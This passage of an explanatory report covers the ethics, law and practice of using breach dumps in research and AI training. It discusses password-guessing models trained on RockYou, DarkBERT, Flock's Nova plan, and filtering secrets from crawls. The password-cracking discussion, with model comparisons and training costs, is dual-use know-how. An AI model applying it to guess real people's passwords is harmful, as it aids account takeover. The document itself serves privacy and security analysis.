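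Wolverhampton's legal advice is less reliable. The university reads the GDPR as allowing scientific research on data originally collected for any purpose, apparently without new consent. CNIL's guidance shows that this rule covers a change of purpose and does not make a leaked source lawful. A board that followed the university's reading could approve a project that a data protection authority would stop.

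### The conference rules

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so conference reviewers can act as a second check. The four leading security conferences all consider ethics, but they ask authors for different things:

| Conference | What authors must provide | Is a board's approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | An ethics appendix is strongly encouraged but not mandatory | No, according to the 2026 guidelines, which it still recommends |
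| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | An ethics statement with every submission, detailing steps to reduce harm if the data is personal or sensitive | The call does not say, but a paper can be rejected on ethical grounds |
| ACM CCS 2026 | An ethics section if the paper raises concerns, for example by using people's data | "Neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" |
| NDSS Symposium 2027 | An optional section, but authors of work on data from people should disclose any ethics review and discuss how they dealt with concerns | An exemption may not be enough |

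None of these rules explicitly mentions leaked or stolen datasets. USENIX came closest in 2026, when it listed studying data "that users expect and desire to be private" as a possible violation of rights, even if it causes no tangible harm. That description fits most datasets leaked in breaches. ACM CCS refers authors to the same policy. The AI conference FAccT (2026) also tells authors that an ethics board's approval may not resolve every ethical concern.

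USENIX has changed its requirements repeatedly. It made ethics sections mandatory for 2025. For 2026, it asked for an appendix of up to a page that identified everyone the research might affect, listed the harms that remained after any precautions, and justified both doing the research and publishing it. Chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. For 2027, USENIX expects established research methods to need only limited ethical analysis. Training another model on RockYou may not qualify. Under the 2026 guidelines, following an earlier paper's procedure is not a sufficient justification, because the circumstances and the state of knowledge may have changed.

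Open science rules can conflict with careful handling of stolen data. USENIX wants authors to release the datasets, code and models needed to check their results. It accepts exceptions, including when release could harm the people studied, but authors must explain them. A team that trained on a breach dump should explain why it is withholding the data and possibly the model. Reviewers may still be able to test the method on invented records.

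### How far papers comply

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied how the four conferences treat ethics. They analysed 99 calls for papers, interviewed 20 researchers, and searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "review board". In 2024, 22.3% of accepted papers contained such terms, from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. Almost no papers contained them until the late 2000s.

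These figures measure attention to ethics, not compliance. Some papers need no ethical discussion, and a paper can mention a review board without having consulted one. The count also covers all security research, so it doesn't show how authors who use leaked data behave. USENIX's first round with mandatory ethics sections is more direct evidence of compliance. Hantke and colleagues report that it had a rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because the sections were missing. That may reflect authors overlooking a new formality more than unethical research. Several interviewees feared that authors would satisfy strict rules with text from a language model instead of thinking about the issues.

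According to the interviews, at conferences with an ethics committee, a reviewer flags a doubtful paper, and one or two committee members read it and question the authors. They then make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. The review can stop publication, but by then the authors have downloaded the dump and trained the model, and they may have put both online. Some researchers have proposed registering studies in advance, as medical researchers do, so that reviewers can object while the plan can still change.

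### A survey of breach victims

*Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (Abramova and Böhme, 2023) shows how the University of Innsbruck in Austria dealt with these problems. In December 2020, somebody published the names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, a French company that sells small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The researchers used the leaked email addresses to invite these customers to a survey about what had happened to them since.

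An email address is personal data under the GDPR, so the researchers needed a legal basis for using it. They couldn't get consent before making contact, so they relied on the public interest, together with the GDPR's safeguards for research and the freedom of science in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They argued that they had no other way to reach many genuine cryptocurrency owners who had been through a data breach. On the survey's first page, they asked for consent to use the answers.

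They consulted the university's data protection officer and then applied to its ethics board with an analysis of risks and benefits. The analysis covered the victims, Ledger, the researchers and the university. The board approved the study after one follow-up request, and the researchers kept it informed while they sent the invitations. Their safeguards were:

- deleting every field except the email address
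- keeping the addresses on a secure USB drive in a safe, and opening them only on a computer that was offline
- limiting access to authorised members of the research group
- sending each person a single invitation, without a name or a personal link
- explaining how they were using the address and whom to contact
- inviting people in batches, so that they could stop once they had enough answers
- deleting the addresses after the survey

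The researchers sent about 31,600 invitations. 186 people agreed to start the survey, and the final analysis used 104 responses. Eleven people objected to the use of their address, six asked for it to be deleted, and four wrote to support the research. Among the useful findings, two respondents reported receiving a tampered device that appeared to come from Ledger, and 30 had at least moderate fears for their physical safety.

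About 0.6% of those invited agreed to take the 25-minute survey. Agreeing to the use of a record is less work, but a team that followed Chiasson's suggestion of seeking consent afterwards would probably still lose almost all of a dataset if it waited for explicit consent.

One weakness is that the researchers downloaded the dump the day after it appeared and applied to the board the following summer, so the board could decide whether they should contact the victims but not whether they should acquire the data. The board's approval was also not a regulator's ruling, and CNIL's position on manifestly unlawful datasets suggests that a French authority might have disagreed about the legal basis. Still, the researchers could end the study by deleting the addresses and keeping only answers that people had chosen to give, whereas a team that trains a model also has to decide what happens to the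 model.

### What a good application contains

Suppose a university team wants to train a password-guessing model on a breach dump. It should apply before downloading anything. Waldek and colleagues recommend talking to the board early, and credit part of their success to its chair, who advised them before they submitted. The team's application might contain the following:

| Subject | What the team could write |
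|---|---|
| Source | Which website the passwords came from, how they got out, who distributes the copy, and the result of the legal checks |
| Necessity | Why invented passwords, published statistics or a smaller sample would not answer the question |
| Fields removed | Usernames, email addresses and IP addresses, deleted before anyone looks at the data, along with passwords that contain full names or phone numbers |
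| Storage | An encrypted disk on a computer without an internet connection, with no copies on laptops or in ordinary backups |
| Access | Two named researchers, who agree in writing not to identify anyone or try a password on a real account |
| Release of data | None, only a description of the source and total figures, with no real passwords as examples |
| Release of weights | None until the team has tested what the model memorised, and then only to researchers who accept written conditions |
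| Deletion date | A fixed date for the dump and every cleaned copy, and a separate date for deciding whether to keep the model |

The entry on weights (the model's trained parameters, which may contain pieces of the data) is the easiest to forget because most guidance on illicit data predates large language models. The team should also give the board a reason for each precaution.

The application should say what the team will do if something goes wrong, such as if its copy of the data leaks or somebody in the data complains. If the material is violent or distressing, the application should also say how the team will protect its researchers. Waldek and colleagues limited how long team members could look at the extremist posts, and agreed to tell the police if they found a specific threat to public safety.

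### Developers without a board

Commercial developers usually don't have to seek ethics approval. In the United States, institutions that receive federal research money promise the government they will follow the Common Rule, and some extend it to all their research. A company that trains a model with its own money has normally made no such promise. Conference rules apply to its staff only if they submit a paper, and USENIX's 2026 guidelines let authors without access to an ethics board say so and explain their reasoning.

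A company can therefore train a product on leaked messages without explaining its decision to any outside reviewer, although data protection and copyright law still apply. It could prepare the same application and give it to employees who don't work on the product and have the power to refuse. That would be weaker than independent review, but it would produce a written record of where the data came from and why somebody thought the company could use it.

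## Models built on breach dumps: password research, threat intelligence and commercial products

Password-guessing models are the clearest case of researchers deliberately training on stolen data. Researchers have done this since at least 2009, and the first models to use neural networks followed in 2016. Companies also use breach dumps, for example to warn people that their details have leaked or to help police find out who owns a car.

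### Why surveys are a poor substitute

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that nobody can easily turn back into the original. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess a password, scramble it the same way and check whether the result matches a stolen hash. *PassGAN* (Hitaj, 2017) reports that tools such as HashCat can check billions of guesses per second, so a password is safe only if it comes very late in the attacker's list of guesses. Researchers can't estimate its position without knowing which passwords people choose and how often.

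People behave differently in a survey because they have no account to protect, and surveys are also far too small to capture rare passwords. The RockYou list covers 32.6 million accounts and about 14.3 million different passwords. A few are extremely common and most are rare, so a survey of 1,000 people would pick up "123456" and miss almost everything else.

Leaks also show how a website's rules and its users' language affect the passwords people choose. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) compared eight leaks from 2009 to 2016. About 93% of passwords from the free web host 000webhost consisted of letters and digits, probably because the site required both. Users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao chose digit-only passwords more often than users of the other sites, perhaps because they were less used to the Latin alphabet.

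Researchers sometimes get real passwords from a website's owner rather than from a leak. But *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) points out that they usually can't share this private data, so other teams can't check the results. Most published models therefore rely on leaks.

### How a strength meter scores a password

The simplest password models count what follows what. The basic model that Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *KAPG* looks at the last four characters and works out the probability of each possible next one from a leaked list:

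P(next character) = (times that character follows those four) ÷ (times those four appear)

If "love" appears 10,000 times in the list and "1" comes next 1,000 times, the probability of "1" after "love" is 0.1. If a four-character sequence never appears in the list, the model falls back on the last three characters, then two, then one. A neural network estimates these probabilities with adjustable parameters instead of a table of counts, and can use all the preceding characters in the password.

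The probability of a complete password is the product of these probabilities. With invented figures, a model might score "love12" like this:

| Next character | Probability, given what came before | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| l | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| o | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| v | 0.4 | 0.006 |
| e | 0.9 | 0.0054 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00054 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.000162 |
| end of password | 0.3 | 0.0000486 |

The model gives "love12" a probability of about 1 in 20,600. A strength meter has to convert this into a guess number, which is how many passwords an attacker using the same model would try first. A sensible attacker starts with the most probable password and works down. Counting every more probable password would take far too long for a strong one, so researchers estimate the number by sampling. The meter draws *n* passwords at random from the model, keeps those that are more probable than the one it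 is scoring, and calculates:

guess number ≈ (1/*n*) × (sum of 1/*p* for each password it kept)

Here *p* is the probability of the sampled password. Suppose the meter draws ten passwords and three of them are more probable than "love12", with probabilities of 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The estimate is (50 + 1,000 + 10,000) ÷ 10, or 1,105 guesses. Dividing by *p* corrects for common passwords turning up more often in the sample. A password with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up about once in 1,000 draws and counts for 1,000 when it does, so on average it adds exactly one guess to the estimate. Ten draws give a very rough answer, and a real meter would use many thousands.

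Even without sampling, we know the guess number of "love12" is at most about 20,600, because no more than 20,600 passwords can each have a probability above 1 in 20,600. Yang and colleagues' meter rates a password as weak below 10⁷ guesses, medium up to 10¹⁴ and strong beyond that. At a billion guesses per second, an attacker would make 10⁷ guesses in a hundredth of a second and 10¹⁴ in about 28 hours, though a website can slow this down a great deal by using a hash that takes longer to compute.

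One unusual letter can make a password much less probable. Suppose the user replaces "v" with "q", that "q" follows "lo" with a probability of 0.0005, and that "e" follows "loq" with a probability of 0.02. If the other figures stay the same, the password becomes 36,000 times less probable, at about 1 in 740 million, and might now count as medium. A meter can also show which characters make a password stronger. *Interpretable Probabilistic Password Strength Meters via Deep Learning* (2020) breaks down a password's probability to give each character its own score. The "e" in "love12" would get a very low score because it is easy to guess from the first three letters.

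The accuracy of a guess number depends on the model behind it. Yang and colleagues tested how well the rankings of six meters matched the real popularity of passwords, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their own meter scored 0.53, and the other five scored between 0.35 and 0.47. All six would still rate some users' weak passwords as strong.

### From PassGAN to PassGPT+

Older guessing tools use rules written by people, such as turning "password" into "p4s5w0rd". Hitaj's PassGAN was an attempt to guess passwords without such rules. It has two neural networks that improve by competing: one generates passwords, and the other learns to distinguish them from real leaked ones. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, HashCat and PassGAN together matched 51% to 73% more passwords than HashCat alone. PassGPT, from 2023, works more like a chatbot and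 predicts one character at a time.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Bridging the Gap* reports that PassGPT guessed 41.9% of a test set in a billion attempts, while *PassGPT+* reports 19.37% in 100 million. Researchers also clean their data differently and set different limits on password length. Corrias and colleagues therefore rebuilt six models and tested them under the same conditions, which took over 15,000 hours of computing. They trained each model on about 80% of a leak, tested it on the rest and allowed it 500 million guesses. They first removed from the training data every password that also appeared in the test set, so a model could not score by repeating passwords it was trained on.

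| Model | Year | Passwords guessed, same leak | Passwords guessed, another website's leak | Passwords of 11–12 characters guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 2016 | 49.2% | 27.7% | 11.6% |
| PassGPT | 2023 | 37.2% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| PLR-GAN | 2021 | 14.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| PassFlow | 2022 | 12.8% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| VGPT2 | 2022 | 11.8% | 4.8% | Under 0.1% |
| PassGAN | 2017 | 8.9% | 3.6% | Under 0.1% |

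The oldest model, FLA, did best overall. FLA and PassGPT both generate a password one character at a time, which seems to suit the task better than newer designs that produce the whole password at once. FLA guessed 47% of rare passwords. Corrias and colleagues think this was possible because many rare passwords are slight variations on common ones.

They also measured how much stolen data a model needs, which is useful to an ethics board. FLA guessed 56.1% of the test set after training on 1 million RockYou passwords and 60.5% after training on 10 million. A team using FLA could therefore train on a tenth of the data and lose only 4.4 percentage points. PassGPT gained much more from the extra data, rising from 31.0% to 48.9%, so a team that prefers it has a better reason to ask for the full list.

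Leaked lists also go out of date. A model trained on passwords from 2009 has no reason to expect an "i" after "cov", but anyone who lived through the pandemic would. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a separate collection of popular words, names and titles. For each new character, their system, KAPG, finds the ten entries in the collection that best match what it has written so far, and mixes the two sources:

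P = (1 − λ) × P(from the leak) + λ × P(from the collection)

The weight λ is larger when the entries match well. In the paper's example, this raises the probability of "i" after "cov" from 0.05 to 0.35.

The researchers tested KAPG on twelve leaks, six Chinese and six English, dating from 2009 to 2020. On average it guessed 36.5% more passwords than three other models when the training and test passwords came from the same site, and 74.7% more when they came from different sites. But it only equalled two strong models, FLA and RFGuess. The detailed comparisons also assume 10²⁵ guesses, which would take about 300 million years at a billion per second, so they are weak evidence about real attacks. KAPG's practical advantage is speed, as it trained in about a minute while FLA took more than a day. It also did nearly as well with 180,000 training passwords as with 1.8 million.

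Some of the evidence that passwords follow the news is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues found "ppe" among the most frequent popular terms in a 2020 leak from Mathway, a learning site, and linked it to personal protective equipment. But "pepper" and "slipper" also contain those letters, and many of the passwords were probably older than the pandemic.

In *PassGPT+*, researchers took GPT-2, a small language model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords of up to ten characters. With 100 million guesses, the resulting model matched 22.53% of the test passwords and 17.72% of a sample from a 2020 leak, from which the researchers had removed every RockYou password. A list stolen in 2009 can therefore help someone guess passwords in use a decade later.

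The researchers attribute the improvement over PassGPT to GPT-2's language pretraining, but they also used a larger model and trained it for three passes over the data instead of one. They acknowledge that they didn't test these changes separately. Training took 30 hours on one consumer graphics card, so anyone with the list and a gaming computer could do the same.

Researchers would have less need for breach dumps if general language models could guess passwords as well as models trained on those dumps. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three general models 20,000 invented user profiles, with names, birthdays and hobbies, and asked for ten guesses at each person's password. The best model guessed correctly for 1.34% of the profiles, while traditional methods reached between 17% and 33%.

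However, the three models had only about a billion parameters or fewer, and the passwords, like the profiles, were artificial, so the experiment shows little about what the best models of 2026 could do. *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026) describes a study of whether ChatGPT could replace models like PassGAN, particularly for passwords in languages other than English. A model that succeeded might still have relied on stolen data, because it could have learned from copies of RockYou in a web crawl.

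### Whether researchers should release the weights

Corrias and colleagues give four reasons for considering their use of leaked passwords ethical:

- The lists are "publicly available".
- Using them causes no additional harm.
- The team didn't use email addresses, phone numbers or usernames that could link a password to a person.
- The data is essential for research.

These are familiar arguments for studying a dump. They don't work as well for publishing the weights of a model trained on one.

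The argument that the data is already public is strong for RockYou, because anyone who extracts a RockYou password from a model could have found it more easily in the list itself. It fails for a dump that websites have taken down or that only a few criminals trade, because a model trained on it might become the easiest way to recover parts of it.

The claim about harm leaves out people who are not in the dump. In the MAYA tests, FLA trained only on RockYou guessed 31.5% of the LinkedIn test passwords and 30.1% of those from Mail.ru, a Russian email service. A thief with newly stolen hashes could therefore use the published weights to guess the passwords of people who never used RockYou. But thieves already have good tools. HashCat beat every model except FLA on the two smallest leaks, and in *PassGPT+* it was still slightly ahead after 100,000 guesses. Publishing a model therefore makes an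 already possible attack somewhat easier.

Removing usernames protects ordinary passwords well. If a model produces "maria1987", nobody can tell whether it memorised the password or made it up, or which of many Marias it belongs to. The protection is weaker for a long, unusual password, especially if an attacker already knows how it begins and can ask the model to complete it.

The published scores can't show how often this would work. Corrias and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models go beyond memorisation, since every correct guess was a password missing from the training data. But a model can learn general patterns and still memorise particular passwords. A team deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know how many rare training passwords it reproduces, which the MAYA tests don't measure.

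A team may need leaked passwords to train a model without needing to release the model itself. Other researchers can often check the work by running the code on their own copy of the password list. *PassGPT+* says its code will be released under a licence for academic research and defensive auditing. The licence wouldn't stop a criminal from using the code and a public list to train the same model.

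There is one good defensive reason to distribute weights: with a copy of the model, a strength meter can run in the user's browser, so the password never has to leave the computer. FLA is small enough for this, at 5.5 megabytes. The demonstration by Yang and colleagues instead sends each password to a server as the user types it. It also uses a large language model such as DeepSeek to suggest stronger passwords, and if another company ran that model, the user would have to trust that company too.

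A password model can also reveal things other than passwords. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) describes a model that adapts to a website by using its users' email addresses. The paper warns that someone with the adapted model might be able to work out whether a particular address was used to adapt it, and so whether that person had an account, which is itself a secret on a site like Ashley Madison. It describes the risk as marginal in its own set-up and proposes limiting it with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical bound on how much any one record can affect a model.

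Yang and colleagues suggest that a website's password-strength meter should keep learning from new users' passwords. In their simulation, they added a million RockYou passwords to the collection of a meter trained on Chinese passwords, and its accuracy score for RockYou users rose from 0.42 to 0.46. The meter would store short sequences of characters and their frequencies rather than whole passwords. They admit that these sequences can still reveal something about users' habits, particularly on a small site. An attacker could also register many accounts with chosen passwords to make the meter rate weak passwords as strong.

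On balance, the four reasons justify releasing a model's weights only if it was trained on a list like RockYou, which is old, very easy to find and free of usernames, and only after the team has tested what the model memorised. The team should not publish the weights of a model trained on a recent or obscure dump.

### Leaks from criminals, and text from the dark web

Sometimes the people in a leak are criminals. Conti, a ransomware gang, locked victims' computers and demanded payment to unlock them. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 168,000 of the messages to find out how the business worked.

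"Money Over Morals: A Business Analysis of Conti Ransomware" used the ransomware gang's leaked chats to trace payments, without training a model on them. The researchers found 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats and read the messages around each one to learn whether it was for a salary, an expense or a ransom. A native Russian speaker helped with the slang that machine translation missed. The researchers also noticed that the gang often split a ransom between two accounts as soon as it arrived, in exact proportions such as 20% and 80%. By looking for this pattern in public Bitcoin records, they found $83.9 million in likely ransom payments to Conti and the gang's earlier operation, Ryuk.

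The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed a minimal increase in risk, because the chats were already widely available and the members used false names. The researchers found no personally identifiable information in the part they analysed. They didn't try to identify anyone, and they left out members' real names even when other people had already published them.

They did, however, publish the 666 addresses with labels. Members had sent much of their pay to exchanges such as Gemini and Binance, which check their customers' identities, and the researchers point out that this could help investigators trace them. The researchers identified nobody, but they made it easier for others to. This seems justified for people who extorted money from hospitals, but less so for everyone on the payroll, because the chats show that some employees didn't know they were working for criminals.

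Hudson Rock built a chatbot from the leaked chats of the Black Basta gang. Anyone who builds a chatbot this way needs to remove names beforehand, because they have less control over the chatbot's answers than an author, who can leave names out while writing a paper.

DarkBERT is a language model for security researchers, developed by the Korean university KAIST and S2W, a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats. Its developers removed details from the data before training. For *DarkBERT*, Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) collected 6.1 million pages from the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software such as Tor. Some pages there offer stolen data, so a model trained on them could memorise it. The team saved only text, partly to avoid storing illegal images.

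The researchers removed pages with little content and duplicates, and cut back the most common topics. Removing duplicates alone shrank the hacking pages by about 76%, far more than any other category. The researchers then replaced the following with neutral markers:

- email addresses and phone numbers
- web addresses
- IP addresses
- Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin addresses
- any unbroken string of 38 or more characters, such as a long hash or a piece of program code

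The list of what gets masked doesn't include people's names, street addresses or ordinary passwords. A 16-digit card number would be too short to count as a long string. The masking therefore reduces what the model could learn about people but doesn't make the text anonymous.

To measure how masking affected performance, the team trained a second version on the unmasked text. The two versions scored almost the same at sorting pages by topic, and both scored 94.3 out of 100 on one of the test sets. The masked version was better at recognising the websites where ransomware gangs publish stolen files, scoring 84.1 against 80.0, although the data included only 105 such pages. A security tool can recognise a page selling stolen logins without identifying their owners.

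Jin and colleagues planned to release only the masked version of the model and to keep the training text private. They tried to extract sensitive details from the masked model by asking it to fill in missing words and suggest related ones, and concluded that this was not feasible. These tests are fairly simple, and a determined attacker might use better methods.

### Warning people and identifying them

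Companies that handle breach data can use it to warn the people whose details it contains. Have I Been Pwned's *Woflow Data Breach*, for example, describes how the extortion group ShinyHunters named Woflow, a company that manages data for merchants, as a victim in March 2026 and later published more than two terabytes of files. It lists the kinds of data exposed (email addresses, names, phone numbers and physical addresses) but doesn't show anyone's actual details. The page also carries an advertisement for identity theft protection, a way to make money from the breach by offering help to its victims.

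The service has to keep email addresses so that people can look themselves up, but it can check a password without identifying the user. The user's software hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the result. The service replies with every leaked hash that begins with those characters, and the software looks for a match on the user's device. Neither kind of check requires a trained model or makes the dump easier to get.

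Flock Safety, an American company, considered a very different use for breach data. Police in more than 5,000 communities use its licence plate cameras. In May 2025, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* revealed a product called Nova, based on leaked slides, chat messages and meeting audio. Nova would let police "jump from LPR to person", meaning from a licence plate reader to the driver and then to relatives and associates. According to one internal message, Nova supported 20 data sources, which each police agency could switch on or off.

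One planned source was data from the 2021 hack of ParkMobile, a parking app. Drivers had given the app their plate numbers to pay for parking. According to Gizmodo's *License Plate Reading Firm Reportedly Building a Surveillance Tool for Cops*, the stolen records connect those plates to phone numbers, email addresses and sometimes home addresses. Police could have used them to identify a driver from a single photograph of a car.

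Some Flock employees objected. "I was pretty horrified to hear we use stolen data in our system," one wrote in an internal chat. The employee thought that using stolen data could encourage more theft, and asked whether data stolen from Flock should then go into everyone else's systems. Flock first responded publicly that Nova helped investigators analyse data they could already get, and that customers chose what to put into it.

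Later that month Flock announced that Nova would not include breach data. According to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*, an executive told staff that investigators had asked for the data to help solve crimes such as child abuse and human trafficking. The executive said Flock had only been discussing what was possible, and had rejected the idea after its normal policy review. In *Correcting the Record* (2025), Flock Safety accused the original article of relying on "dubious sources", including rumours and early product discussions, and confirmed that some police agencies testing Nova were already using their own breach data.

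The accounts conflict on whether Nova ever contained stolen data. The employee's message suggests that it did, while the executive described its use as only an idea. Given the timing, the publicity and staff objections probably influenced the decision, even if a review was already under way. Flock promised only that it would not supply such data itself. Agencies can connect their own records to Nova and share them with other agencies, so breach data that an officer had copied into a police file might still get in.

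Nova was a tool for looking people up, and neither Flock nor 404 Media describes training a model on the ParkMobile records. That made Flock's decision easier to carry out, since it could simply leave out a data source.

The ParkMobile plan differs from a password meter or a breach warning mainly in its effect on the people whose data was stolen. A warning helps them directly, and a meter helps other people without identifying them. Nova would have used drivers' stolen data to help police find them, including the great majority who were not suspected of any crime. It needed their identities because a plate number would have been useless without a name or address. It would also have exposed the stolen records to many more people, and any payment to a seller would have rewarded the trade in them.

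The same questions can distinguish two versions of one product. Suppose a fraud-detection company holds millions of logins it has recovered from criminals, and wants to train a model for banks. It could remove the usernames and train the model to recognise passwords that attackers are likely to try, so that banks can ask customers to change them. The customers would benefit, the company wouldn't need to know whose passwords they were, and it could keep the dump and the weights private.

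Alternatively, the company could keep the names, phone numbers and addresses, and train the model to judge whether a person applying for a loan is genuine. This might stop some fraud, but a bank could turn someone down because a thief had stolen their details, and the applicant would probably never learn why. The model would depend on people's identities, and every answer it gave a bank would reveal a little of what was in the dump. The company would find it much harder to argue that the people in the data would have agreed.

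## Removing personal data and secrets before and during training

Flock knew which stolen records it was considering, but a developer who trains on a web crawl usually has no list of the leaked data in it. The developer can remove as much personal data and as many secrets as possible before training, then train in a way that makes the model less likely to memorise the rest. Every available method misses something, and the misses matter more in a large crawl.

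### What audits have found

Leon scanned 2.67 billion web pages, or 400 terabytes of data, and found about 12,000 working keys and passwords. He used a program that looks for strings shaped like keys and passwords, then tries each one on the service it belongs to. He counted only those that worked, so the total leaves out expired keys and anything the program couldn't test.

The 11,908 secrets appeared on 2.76 million pages, an average of at least 230 pages each. About 63% were on more than one page, and one key for the mapping service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. Many had leaked by accident. For example, website developers had written nearly 1,500 keys for the email service Mailchimp into the code of public pages.

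*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) describes a later and much larger scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, which found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Both scans found about 30 per terabyte. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Deleting such a key from a training set doesn't protect anyone if the key still works and remains online, so whoever finds it should also tell the owner or the service. Leon's company helped services revoke several thousand of the keys it found.

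Image datasets also contain personal data. DataComp CommonPool is a list of links to 12.8 billion captioned images, which its curators took from Common Crawl. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the images. They used software to read the text in the images and flag possible personal data, then checked the flagged images by hand because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates.

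They also searched for résumés and found 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these to real people with an online presence, mostly on LinkedIn. From this sample, they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of children.

Hong and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a document came from a breach or from the person it described. They traced one military document containing a social security number to a social media account in that person's name. But the copy in CommonPool came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

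CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. In their own test, the software detected about 91% of faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces in the full dataset.

### Blocking known sites

The easiest defence is a blocklist that excludes every page from known shadow libraries, leak forums and similar sites. The developer only has to check each page's web address, not its text. But a blocklist misses new sites, as well as stolen text that somebody has copied to an ordinary blog, code repository or image host. Blocking a whole image host would also remove millions of harmless pictures.

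Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, excludes sites whose owners have barred AI crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules that were in force when a page was crawled. According to *Apertus* (2025), the team instead collected the robots.txt files of large sites in January 2025 and applied them to all its web data from 2013 to 2024. If a site had since barred AI crawlers, the team removed its older pages too. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

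This is a good way to respect owners who changed their minds, but it does little to remove stolen data. The operator of a leak site has no reason to opt out on behalf of the people in the leak, and the Apertus team kept pages from sites without a robots.txt file.

### Finding secrets in the remaining text

A pattern detector looks for strings with a particular format, such as letters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. It is fast enough to run on trillions of tokens. The Apertus team used patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, but did not search for names, phone numbers or passwords. It also left personal data in its code and mathematics datasets because patterns raise too many false alarms there. This exception is a weakness because programmers often leave working keys in code.

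The number 2147483647 shows why false alarms are common. It is a standard constant in programming, but it also looks like a phone number in Dallas. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran improved patterns over the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the results by hand:

| Type | Strings flagged | Estimated number that were real | Share real |
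|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers without a country code | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |

They didn't measure how many real addresses and numbers the patterns missed, because that would have meant reading a large amount of unflagged text.

A trained detector can also use context. It might recognise "maria1987" as a password because it follows the line "my login is", whereas no pattern distinguishes it from a username. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of leaks in the source files of scientific papers, tested six language models on a set containing 50 credentials. Four models found all 50 and the other two found 49, with at most five false alarms. The models also found nearly all of the 44 items of personal information, but with 7 to 21 false alarms.

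Model-based detectors are expensive to run on whole training sets, and Subramani and colleagues consider them too slow for it. The six models in the test cost between $0.04 and $3 per million tokens, so checking the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would cost between $600,000 and $45 million. It would be cheaper to use pattern matching on every page and a language model only on pages that look suspicious.

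Even a very good detector leaves many secrets behind. Suppose a crawl contains one million different secrets and the detector finds 99% of them:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10,000 secrets left

A second detector that also finds 99% of secrets would reduce the 10,000 that remain to 100, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. In practice, both are likely to miss the same things, such as passwords that look like ordinary words. Repeated secrets aren't much easier to catch, because a pattern that misses a string once will usually miss every copy. The remaining secrets may therefore include some that appear thousands of times, which are the ones a model is most likely to memorise.

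The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the crawl. If the same detector checks a billion harmless strings and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it removes a million harmless strings along with the 990,000 real secrets. Setting the detector to flag more strings would catch more secrets but also damage more ordinary text.

### Replacing or deleting what is found

The developer then has to decide how much to remove. The Apertus team replaced each address or account number with a marker naming its type. This keeps the sentence readable, so the model can still learn that an email address usually follows "contact us at". *DarkBERT: A Language Model for the Dark Side of the Internet* found that similar masking barely affected the model's performance.

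Replacement works badly on a breach dump. If a page lists 5,000 email addresses, each followed by a password, replacing the addresses still leaves 5,000 real passwords. The developer should treat a large number of matches on one page as a sign that the whole page is a leak and delete it. Deletion also removes names, messages and other details that the detector wasn't designed to find. But deleting a long article because it contains one phone number would lose useful text for very little gain in privacy.

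Researchers disagree about whether removing some personal data protects the rest. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that a model may memorise the remaining details instead. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borkar and others as evidence that better filtering also helps protect examples the filter missed. Either way, a developer can't assume that filtering out 99% of the secrets reduces the leaks by 99%.

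### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text from a training set, which makes a model less likely to memorise it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped passages by how often they appeared in the training data, from 2 to 900 times. The share that could be extracted rose by about the same amount each time the number of copies grew tenfold. Some passages with only a few copies could still be extracted, so deduplication reduces leaks but does not eliminate them.

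Most deduplication compares whole documents or long passages, so it misses a short secret repeated across many different pages. A key that a web design firm uses on 50 clients' sites could remain in the data 50 times because the sites have little else in common. Several versions of a dump can also remain if people have sorted it differently or merged it with other leaks.

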